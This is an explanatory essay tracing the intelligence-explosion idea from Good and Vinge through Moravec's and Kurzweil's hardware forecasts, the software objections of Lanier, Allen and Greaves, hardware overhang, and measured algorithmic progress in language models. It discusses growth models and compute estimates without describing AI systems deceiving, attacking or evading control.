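# Self-improving intelligence beyond human comprehension, and whether hardware, software or biology would produce it

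## 1951 to 1993: the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in intelligence in which each improved system helps to produce a better one. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In its usual form, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better successor, which does the same, and after enough rounds the newest system is so much more intelligent than humans that they can no longer understand what it does. Some proponents expect this to take decades, others a few days. Critics have doubted that the process would start, or that it would go far or fast if it did.

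Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, judged by what a system does and not by whether it is conscious. Psychologists dispute whether people have one such general ability, but the argument depends little on the answer. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) points out that a system could also use a narrower skill, such as programming, to improve that same skill repeatedly. A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

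Hardware is the physical machinery that a mind or program runs on, and compute is the amount of calculation it supplies. Software is the algorithms, data, trained models and methods that determine what the hardware does. An engineer can try to make a machine more intelligent by improving either. The biological route is to change living brains or the genes that build them. The time needed for one round of improvement differs greatly between the three. A programmer can run a new version of a program minutes after writing it, but a new chip has to be manufactured first, and a child with altered genes needs about twenty years to become a researcher.

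Recursive self-improvement is the process in which a system, or a line of systems, improves its own ability to make further improvements. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself improves itself, but not recursively, because skill at chess does not help it write chess programs.

The singularity is the break in history that an intelligence explosion would cause. In mathematics, the word means a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, and some of that sense survives in popular use. Chalmers found that some writers apply the word to any technological acceleration with unpredictable consequences, while others use it for a moment when speed and intelligence become infinite.

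### Turing, von Neumann and the word "singularity"

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think. He reasoned that they would not die and could talk with one another to sharpen their wits. These are reasons to expect machines to accumulate knowledge, but they leave out machines designing machines, the step that later defined the idea of an intelligence explosion.

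The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on the mathematician who had helped to plan the first electronic computers, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam's one sentence is the only record of the conversation. It does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The phrase may have been partly a joke between mathematicians, since "essential singularity" is a technical term. Close to such a point, a function comes as near as you like to every possible value, so you cannot predict what happens there from a trend observed far away.

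Von Neumann's own writing suggests that he had technology in general in mind. In *Can We Survive Technology*, an essay published in Fortune in 1955, he argued that industrial progress had always had a margin of safety because it could expand into new territory. By the middle of the century, he argued, the globe had become too small and too poorly organised for the forces at work on it. This worry about powerful inventions in a crowded world does not depend on greater-than-human intelligence.

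I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied the missing step in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The scenario had already appeared in science fiction, and Chalmers traced it to a 1932 story by John Campbell. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point, and after giving talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963, he made it himself at length.

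### Good's argument, step by step

The version that everyone quotes takes up one paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on a theory of how groups of brain cells might represent meaning. Between times he argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". With its unstated step filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

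1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and so on. (Good left this step to the reader.)
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

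Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not show that one will ever exist. He forecast that, more probably than not, someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed forecast counts against his sense of timing, but not against his claim about what would follow if somebody did build one. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its designers would first have to understand the brain, or human thought, a good deal better. He reckoned that although computer components might pulse a million times faster than brain cells, the machine would still have to be "ultraparallel", with enormous numbers of operations going on at once, to match the brain, which works the same way. Good therefore treated the hardware, the principles of thought and the biology of the brain as parts of one unsolved problem, while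 later writers tended to concentrate on one of the three.

His definition is also stricter than necessary for his argument. It requires the machine to outperform everyone at everything, including diplomacy and poetry, but a machine that was hopeless at both could still set off the process if it designed machines well enough.

Design is an intellectual activity, but somebody still has to make the chip, wire the computer, run the program and find out whether the new system is better than the old one. A brilliant designer can shorten the design work, but manufacturing still takes about as long. This objection is stronger against improvements in hardware than in software, where making a new version means little more than copying it. Somebody still has to test the new software, though, which takes time and compute.

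The argument is weakest where it compares the machine with a single person, "any man however clever" in Good's words. Circuit engineers, chemists, programmers and production staff design a computer together, using know-how that none of them holds in full. A machine could beat each of these people at his or her own job and still do less work than all of them together. Its effect would then be like that of adding one excellent worker to a large profession. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out the modern form of this objection, which he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, a single AI is unlikely to matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for a long time most progress in AI would come from that economy and little from any one AI's work on itself.

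Good's defenders can reply that machines can be copied. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets one milestone for a machine with the problem-solving ability of a single human in fields such as mathematics and science, and a later one for a machine equal to the entire computer science community. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind the progress of computing. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its owners could copy the contents of its memory to the next one for very little, and he allowed about ten years for making ten thousand duplicates. By his estimates, copying could close the gap between matching one human and matching the whole community, but Good's paragraph does not account for the expense or the decade it would take.

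A second and possibly better reply is that a machine that surpassed every specialist at once would hold in one place what a profession holds in thousands of heads. By Ulam's account, von Neumann regretted that no single brain seemed able any longer to know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth. Solomonoff argued along the same lines in an afterword to his essay. Scientists exchange ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, and have almost no access to the concepts in each other's heads that never become words. The parts of one large machine would not have this problem, so he expected that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times the science. He had no measurements to support this, and none could have been made in 1985.

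Chalmers later supplied a step missing from Good's argument. If a community of people designed the first machine, and the machine can design better than they can, it can design something better than itself. This establishes only one further step. For the second machine to design a better third, its greater intelligence has to bring a greater ability to design, and the same is true for the third machine. The programs of the period showed little sign of this. Solomonoff recorded that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well on several kinds of problem, but Lenat had not managed to make it devise good rules of thumb for itself.

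Even if each machine can design a better one, Good's conclusion does not follow. An explosion also depends on how much better each machine is and how long it takes to design, and Good's premises specify neither. Yudkowsky remarked that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably".

### Three patterns of growth

An example shows how much those two quantities matter. In it, the first machine has a level of 100 on some scale of intelligence and takes one year to design a successor that is 10% better.

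If every later machine also makes a 10% gain in a year, the level after ten steps is 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259. This is exponential growth, like compound interest. It has no ceiling, but the percentage rate stays constant, so the level doubles about every seven years.

If the gain instead halves at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the level rises from 100 to 110, then 115.5, then about 118, and approaches a limit a little above 121. Chalmers used this case to illustrate diminishing returns, the tendency for each further improvement to take more research effort than the last. It shows that every premise in Good's list can hold while his conclusion fails, because each machine designs a better one for ever, yet the level never gets a quarter of the way from 100 to 200.

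In the third pattern the gain stays at 10%, but each step takes half as long as the one before, because better machines also work faster. The steps take a year, six months, three months, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many steps fit into two years.

| Steps taken | Level, constant 10% gain | Level, gain halves each step | Years passed, one year per step | Years passed, each step half as long |
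|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 10 | 1.998 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 | 25 | 2, less two seconds |

This third pattern is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. It is the only one of the three that is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, and the table shows why nobody should take it literally. By the tenth step, the machines have 17 hours left for all the remaining steps, and they pass ten times the starting level with about two seconds to go. Long before that, the time needed to manufacture a part, run an experiment or send a signal across a computer would set a minimum length for each step, and growth would then slow to an exponential rate or less. Physics would eventually limit the size of the gains as well.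 The corrected picture is more modest but still startling, because a great many steps can happen before growth slows if the minimum is short.

How fast a chain reaction grows depends on both the return from each round and the length of the round. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, and Yudkowsky used it to introduce his own treatment of the intelligence explosion, warning that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. The key number for the pile was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to watch the dials and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the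 prompt neutrons alone had given the same 1.0006, the return per round would have been identical, but the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, with disastrous results.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, turned the accelerating pattern into a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1. Let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Solomonoff then wrote down two relations:

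d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

The first relation makes the community grow at a rate equal to spending times what the money buys. In the second, the price of computing falls faster the more researchers there are to work on it. He set *A* at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the power per dollar every four years, which was his estimate of the trend in 1985. Dividing one relation by the other gives *x* in terms of *c*, and putting that back into the first yields

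d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the squared term, once *c* is large, doubling the community quadruples the speed at which it grows, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes between four and five years with *R* = 1, about eleven with *R* = 0.1, and a little over twenty-one with *R* = 0.01. The explosion therefore takes less than five times as long on a hundredth of the budget, because most of the growth comes at the end, from machines that earlier machines have made cheap.

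For the middle case, Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and, on the existing trend, 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on makes *R* equal to 0.1, and the eleven years would end around 2036. He did not believe in the infinity, noting that one in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He instead expected the community to be at least a hundred times larger by the end of the eleven years.

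Two features of the model limit what it can establish. First, progress in Solomonoff's second relation is strictly proportional to the number of researchers, however many there are and however much they have already discovered, so diminishing returns cannot appear. Solomonoff himself considered the continued fall in the cost of computing the critical assumption. It had held so far only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered. Second, the machines in the model stay at human ability and only become cheaper and more numerous, so all the acceleration comes from hardware. The model describes an explosion of the research population but not of intelligence, though the one might well lead to the other.

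### Vinge's case for an intelligence that takes over its own evolution

Most people encountered the idea in the form given by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway". He thought that von Neumann had been speaking of normal progress. Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman intellect the essential part of the idea, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

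Where Good had argued from a definition, Vinge argued from natural history. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Selection tries out each change in the world itself: a variant lives or dies, and one trial takes a generation. Human beings moved the trials indoors. A person can imagine a course of action, see that it would end badly and drop it, at no greater cost than a moment's thought, and in this way people solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. A mind that ran the same internal trials at much higher speed would be as far from the human past, in his view, as humans are from the lower animals. And if such minds drove progress, one of the things they would produce was minds more intelligent still, "on a still-shorter time scale". Evolution would by then be in the hands of its latest product. (He distinguished a merely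 faster human-like mind from one that differs in kind, and thought the difference profound.)

Vinge's analogy gives a reason for the steps to get shorter, which Good's paragraph does not. He called the result "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth doubles at regular intervals, and steps that keep shrinking fit the hyperbolic pattern. He also had a real precedent in the shift from genetic to mental trial and error, which made the process enormously faster.

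Whether a second shift would do the same depends on what is being tested. An imagined test is only as good as the imaginer's model of the world, whereas natural selection doesn't rely on a model. In mathematics or the logic of a digital circuit, the rules are fully known, so thinking faster turns almost directly into results. But nobody can work out by thought alone how a new alloy will age or what a newly trained program will do in unfamiliar conditions. Even a fast mind has to test these in the real world and wait for the results. Vinge's acceleration would therefore run at full speed in some fields and hardly at all in others, and improving machine intelligence draws on both kinds of field.

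Human history is also an imperfect precedent in a way that favours Vinge's argument. People used their mental trials to improve tools, crops and institutions, but not their own brains. Yudkowsky stressed that humans could not use the gains from farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level methods their neural circuits follow. A machine could use its gains to make all of these kinds of improvement to itself, so he expected its growth to rise sharply above the human curve. His point is fair, but human history contains no example of this feedback loop, so it cannot show how strong the loop would be in machines.

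Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, the route people usually mean by AI.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users would themselves count as superhuman.
- Biology could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

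He suspected that AI was not the easiest route. Pure AI required its builders to understand what a mind is before constructing one, while the hardest problems of development had already been solved in human beings. He called the alternative intelligence amplification, and claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the projects he listed, the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first. He wrote very little about how biology might raise intelligence without a computer attached. His practical proposals for biology were electrodes in the optic nerve and computer links for developing animal embryos, which both join brains to machines.

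The imbalance arises because Vinge based his forecast largely on hardware. He wrote that the first three routes depend "in large part on improvements in computer hardware", which had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades, and he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for making the same prediction for the past thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not consider hardware sufficient. Devising the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so he expected self-aware machines to appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A hardware trend can help predict when an attempt will become feasible, but not when the false starts will end, and Vinge's only allowance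 for them was the 25-year range of his forecast.

Vinge also described how the prediction might fail. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, where participants disagreed widely about the brain's raw computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case 1992 hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would begin to level off around the start of the new century because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work it required, and the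 world would be left with some very powerful computers that it could not improve further.

In that scenario, machines have to take over part of their own design just to keep the ordinary trend going, long before any of them is superhuman. The steady curve Vinge based his dates on therefore already partly measured how well people could use computers to design computers.

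## 1993 to 2025: whether faster hardware would be enough

Vinge's dates depended on how much computing a brain does, and most people at the 1992 workshop accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) began his reasoning with the retina, which he considered the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and which engineers had already tried to imitate.

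### From the retina to the brain

The retina is a paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It picks out edges and movement before it passes the image on to the brain, and robot vision programs do a similar job. By comparing the two, Moravec could put a price in computer instructions on the work of a known piece of tissue. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supplied the intermediate figures:

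1. The retina reports on about a million small patches of the image, and each report amounts to detecting an edge or a movement.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so a complete image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. A computer that keeps up with it has to carry out a billion instructions a second, the speed of an average supercomputer in 1993.
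4. The whole brain does far more than the retina. Moravec's 1993 figure for the brain was ten trillion calculations a second, 10,000 times as many.
5. For most of the century, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a further factor of 10,000 takes about 27 years.

On these figures, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2020, and cheaper machines would do so later. Moravec's own estimate was a little "less than fifty years".

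The fourth step is the weakest. The 1993 essay says only that the figure comes "by extrapolation". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later note on how his forecasts had changed, Moravec explained that he first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume, which raises the total to 100 trillion calculations a second. But by the counts in his 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). Scaling up from the same retina can therefore give anything from one trillion to 100 trillion calculations a second, depending on the measure used.

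All these figures also assume that the rest of the brain uses its tissue as efficiently as the retina does. Moravec argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but that abstract reasoning, which people are not very good at, had evolved over perhaps less than 100,000. The part of the brain that does this reasoning may therefore be less efficient, and a well-written program might match it with much less computing.

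Moravec offered one check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using specialised chips that Moravec rated at about a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

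In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had developed speech recognition systems, instead estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations a second for each connection. His result is much larger than Moravec's because he counted the calculations at every connection, whereas Moravec had estimated the computation an efficient program would need to reproduce what about a thousand neurons achieve together.

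| Estimate | Method | Calculations a second | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ | Before 2043 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections × 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2023, for $1,000 |

Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times Moravec's first one, but the difference matters little to a forecaster who trusts an exponential trend. Kurzweil believed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and at that pace a 2,000-fold increase takes only eleven years.

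He based the trend on 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The doubling time was three years until 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year after that. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the trend, and he argued that a sixth would continue it.

Kurzweil explained the shrinking doubling time with a feedback loop. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *V* the computing power a dollar buys, and *N* the yearly spending on computing. With *a* and *b* as constants, his assumptions are

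*V* = *a W*

d*W*/d*t* = *b N V*

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially if spending stays constant. If spending grows exponentially, their percentage growth rate rises exponentially too, though it stays finite at every date, unlike the rate in Solomonoff's equations. Neither model allows for diminishing returns.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. Around 2020, a processor that cost about $10,000 could perform some 100 trillion operations a second. That matched his revised figure at ten times the price he had forecast, with most of the decade he had allowed still to come. Kurzweil had also written that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020", which was too optimistic by a factor of about 2,000. The amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time had stopped shrinking.

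### Lanier's brittle programs

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought that faster hardware would be enough. In the essay that gave his estimate, Moravec also asked where the software would come from, and judged that AI had so far imitated about a millionth of what was needed. He put his hopes in robotics, where engineers could add abilities to machines a few at a time, roughly in the order animals had evolved them. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He dated the software separately, to around 2030, and the singularity to perhaps 2040 or 2050.

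The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that the software would arrive on any such schedule. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, Lanier (2000) pointed out that faster chips had not made programs correspondingly better. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one took all night even though it was far faster in every respect.

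Part of the trouble is that in many tasks the work grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other makes about a hundred times as many comparisons when there are ten times as many files, so it takes ten times as long even on a chip ten times faster. Lanier also blamed mismatched parts, since the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of their connections, and old code that programmers could neither understand nor afford to replace. He called the underlying problem brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends". A single wrong character, for example, may keep a whole program from running.

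Lanier also considered the hope that a neural network might grow, thanks to Moore's law, until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. (A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the numerical weights that connect its simple units.) He objected that in every known system, the layers that change fast cannot change very much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

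Kurzweil replied to Lanier on Edge in *One Half an Argument*, arguing that complex software need not be brittle, since programs that land aircraft or monitor hospital patients hardly ever fail. He also said users had forgotten how little the old machines could do. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, while in 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50. But he also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years. At that rate it would grow tenfold in twenty years, while hardware, which by his estimate doubled every year, would improve a millionfold, so he conceded most of the gap that Lanier was complaining about.

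Kurzweil's better answer was that people need not write the whole program. Methods such as neural networks organise themselves around the data, so they can become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules. He did not regard them as an easy short cut, and expected ideas to come mainly from the brain. He thought it conservative to predict detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years.

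Moravec's 1998 paper contains stronger evidence on this point than Kurzweil's reply. When ordinary computers reached about 10 million instructions a second, at the end of the 1980s, good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built shape detectors. At 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything from examples. Speech recognition followed the same path. Programs had become too large for anyone to adjust by hand, and faster machines could do the adjusting. In these cases better hardware changed how people made software as well as how fast it ran. But these were narrow tasks, and nobody could yet tell whether the same would work for general intelligence.

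### The complexity brake

Eleven years after Lanier, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves put the objection in another form. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Technology Review, 2011), they argued that intelligent software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows. They called this the complexity brake. As researchers look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. Breakthroughs arrive irregularly and sometimes overturn what the field had considered settled.

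Allen and Greaves also argued against ways around the problem. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, presented their case as a choice among three sources of software: a theory of the brain, a copy of a brain, and equivalent software that engineers build from scratch. Copying a brain still requires a theory, because a scan shows how the parts connect but not what each one does. In their example, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight. They argued that building from scratch also runs into the complexity brake, and that AI research showed no sign of exponential progress.

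A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* to Allen and Greaves's objection that his law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and only describes the past. He compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely although nobody can predict the path of any one molecule. The comparison suits the price of computing, because thousands of engineers contribute small improvements that average out. It suits conceptual breakthroughs less well, because a field may need only a handful, which is too few to average out.

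His second argument was that the brain's design must be fairly small, because it has to fit into the genome. Without its repetitions, the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes, less than many commercial programs. The brain's 100 trillion connections must therefore come from a modest set of patterns repeated many times over, plus whatever the person learns. This is a fair reply to the claim that scientists must work out each circuit separately. But the genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell and a growing body, and even a short description can be very hard to decipher, perhaps taking a century.

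AI Impacts judged that neither fast nor slow progress had been established, because nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Allen and Greaves believed that understanding the brain would be slow and Kurzweil that it would be fast, but both sides expected the crucial software to depend on it. Cannon (2011) rejected this premise in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, the basis of whole brain emulation, but his objection applies equally to a machine that learns.

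### If the software comes last

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, expected that an intelligence explosion would be late but more sudden if Lanier, Allen and Greaves were right that software was the bottleneck. They were criticizing an argument they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge, which assumes that cheap hardware will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades and that the software will follow within about two decades more.

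In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarised their evidence against the second assumption. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Faster machines had clearly helped in fields such as chess and computer vision, but better algorithms often helped more. Important algorithms may also depend on insights and experiments that have to happen in sequence, in which case 10,000 researchers cannot do in one year what 1,000 would do in ten.

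Meanwhile, chips keep improving. Suppose the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. If the software is ready in the first year that a large project can afford to run one human-level system, the project can run one copy at first and two copies two years later. If the software arrives twenty years later, after ten doublings, the same budget runs about a thousand copies from the first day. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, noted that the owners could also use the surplus to run the system at far more than human speed.

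Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He found a late but smooth explosion hard to defend. He considered a sharp explosion more dangerous because it would leave societies unprepared and reward whoever moved first and took less care.

The argument depends on the software arriving more or less complete. If useful parts come earlier, people will run them on whatever hardware is available, and much of the change will happen before the software is complete. The argument also assumes that making the first system takes about as much computing as running it. That seemed reasonable for a program that people write, but training a system that learns turned out to take far more computing than running it.

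### Systems that nobody wrote

Large language models, which became the leading approach to AI in the years after 2017, ended this dispute. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network and a rule for adjusting its weights whenever it predicts the next piece of text badly. Nearly everything the model can do comes from repeating that adjustment over an enormous amount of text. The engineers built these models without a theory of cognition from neuroscience, and they still cannot explain in detail how the finished networks work.

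This counts heavily against Allen and Greaves. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but developers got around it by training systems they did not understand. By 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues had cited signs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI systems were already speeding up AI research. Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods were promising, but wrong to expect the design to come from a region-by-region model of the brain.

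Lanier was closer to right than his tone might suggest. Software did not have to stay brittle, since a trained network can handle a misspelt question that would have stopped a conventional program. But he had also written that Moore's law would not be enough without unforeseen intellectual achievements, and the decisive network design of 2017 was such an achievement.

Moravec came closest to predicting how AI would be developed. In 1993 he expected supercomputers to do the learning for robots, and in 1998 he described factories that train a program once on a large machine and copy the result into many small ones. But he thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Developers did not wait, and the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold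 a year. That is more than a millionfold in a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. Most of the difference came from buying more chips, specialising them and running them for longer.

Both hardware forecasts estimated how fast a machine must be to run a mind, but producing one through training also takes calculation. Training a notable model in 2023 typically took about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A machine as fast as Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, 100 trillion operations a second, would have needed roughly four years to perform them.

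Training also undermines Sandberg's distinction between an early, soft explosion and a late, sharp one. Training a network on a word of text takes about three times as much calculation as processing one. Machines that spend 100 days training a model on a trillion words could therefore, in principle, run it through three trillion words in the next 100 days. That equals the output of about 140,000 people talking day and night. So there can be a large surplus of hardware when the system is finished, even if a shortage of hardware delayed it.

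### How far software gains depend on scale

Progress could still come partly from chips and partly from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the contribution of algorithms, using data from hundreds of published models. It estimated that training to a given level of performance took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. By this measure, software had improved much faster than Moore's law.

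In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind that number. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more or less compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined factor of 21.7 over the older type of network, but the measured factor was 7.9. Even when they added generous estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100.

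Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at different sizes and found much of the missing progress. Before 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes the words of a passage together. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a lower level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that even an early form of Transformer would be 352 times more efficient than the LSTM.

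A second change produced a smaller gain that also depends on size. Developers replaced one published rule for dividing a budget between a larger network and more training text with a better one, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. In the paper's 2026 revision, multiplying all the gains together gives about 3,360, and the earlier estimate is 6.5 times that. The two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

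The reason is that a network's avoidable error falls roughly as a power of its training compute, *C*. If it falls as *C*⁻ᵖ for the Transformer and as *C*⁻ᑫ for the LSTM, with *p* larger than *q*, then the LSTM needs compute proportional to *C* raised to the power *p*/*q* to match the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C* raised to the power *p*/*q* − 1. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage grew by about 63% a year while budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. At that rate, each hundredfold increase in the budget multiplies the advantage by about five.

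The measured speed of software progress therefore depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with one later refinement, which uses only part of the network for each word. Compared with the LSTM, their efficiency rises by 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as a plain Transformer of the same size, so that advantage doesn't grow. The series includes no new inventions after the first model, and the exponential gain over the LSTM comes from making the models larger.

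Ho and colleagues had considered whether new algorithms change the exponents, and had found the effect negligible in their data. But in the historical record, budgets grew over time, so it is easy to mistake a gain from larger budgets for one that came with time. A controlled experiment can separate the two, which is a reason to trust Gundlach and colleagues that the effect exists. Its exact size is much less certain. Their largest models had about 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures depend on the curves continuing unchanged over thousands of times more compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent would change the estimate greatly, and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. The study also stops at 2023, before developers gained much from training models to reason at length.

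If the result is even roughly right, hardware and software are not separate contributions that can be added up. For a very small model, trained with about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms gave a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than Moore's law delivered over the same period. The largest developers gained a factor of thousands from the same published ideas. Scale also affects what people discover, because an algorithm that helps only in large models may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test.

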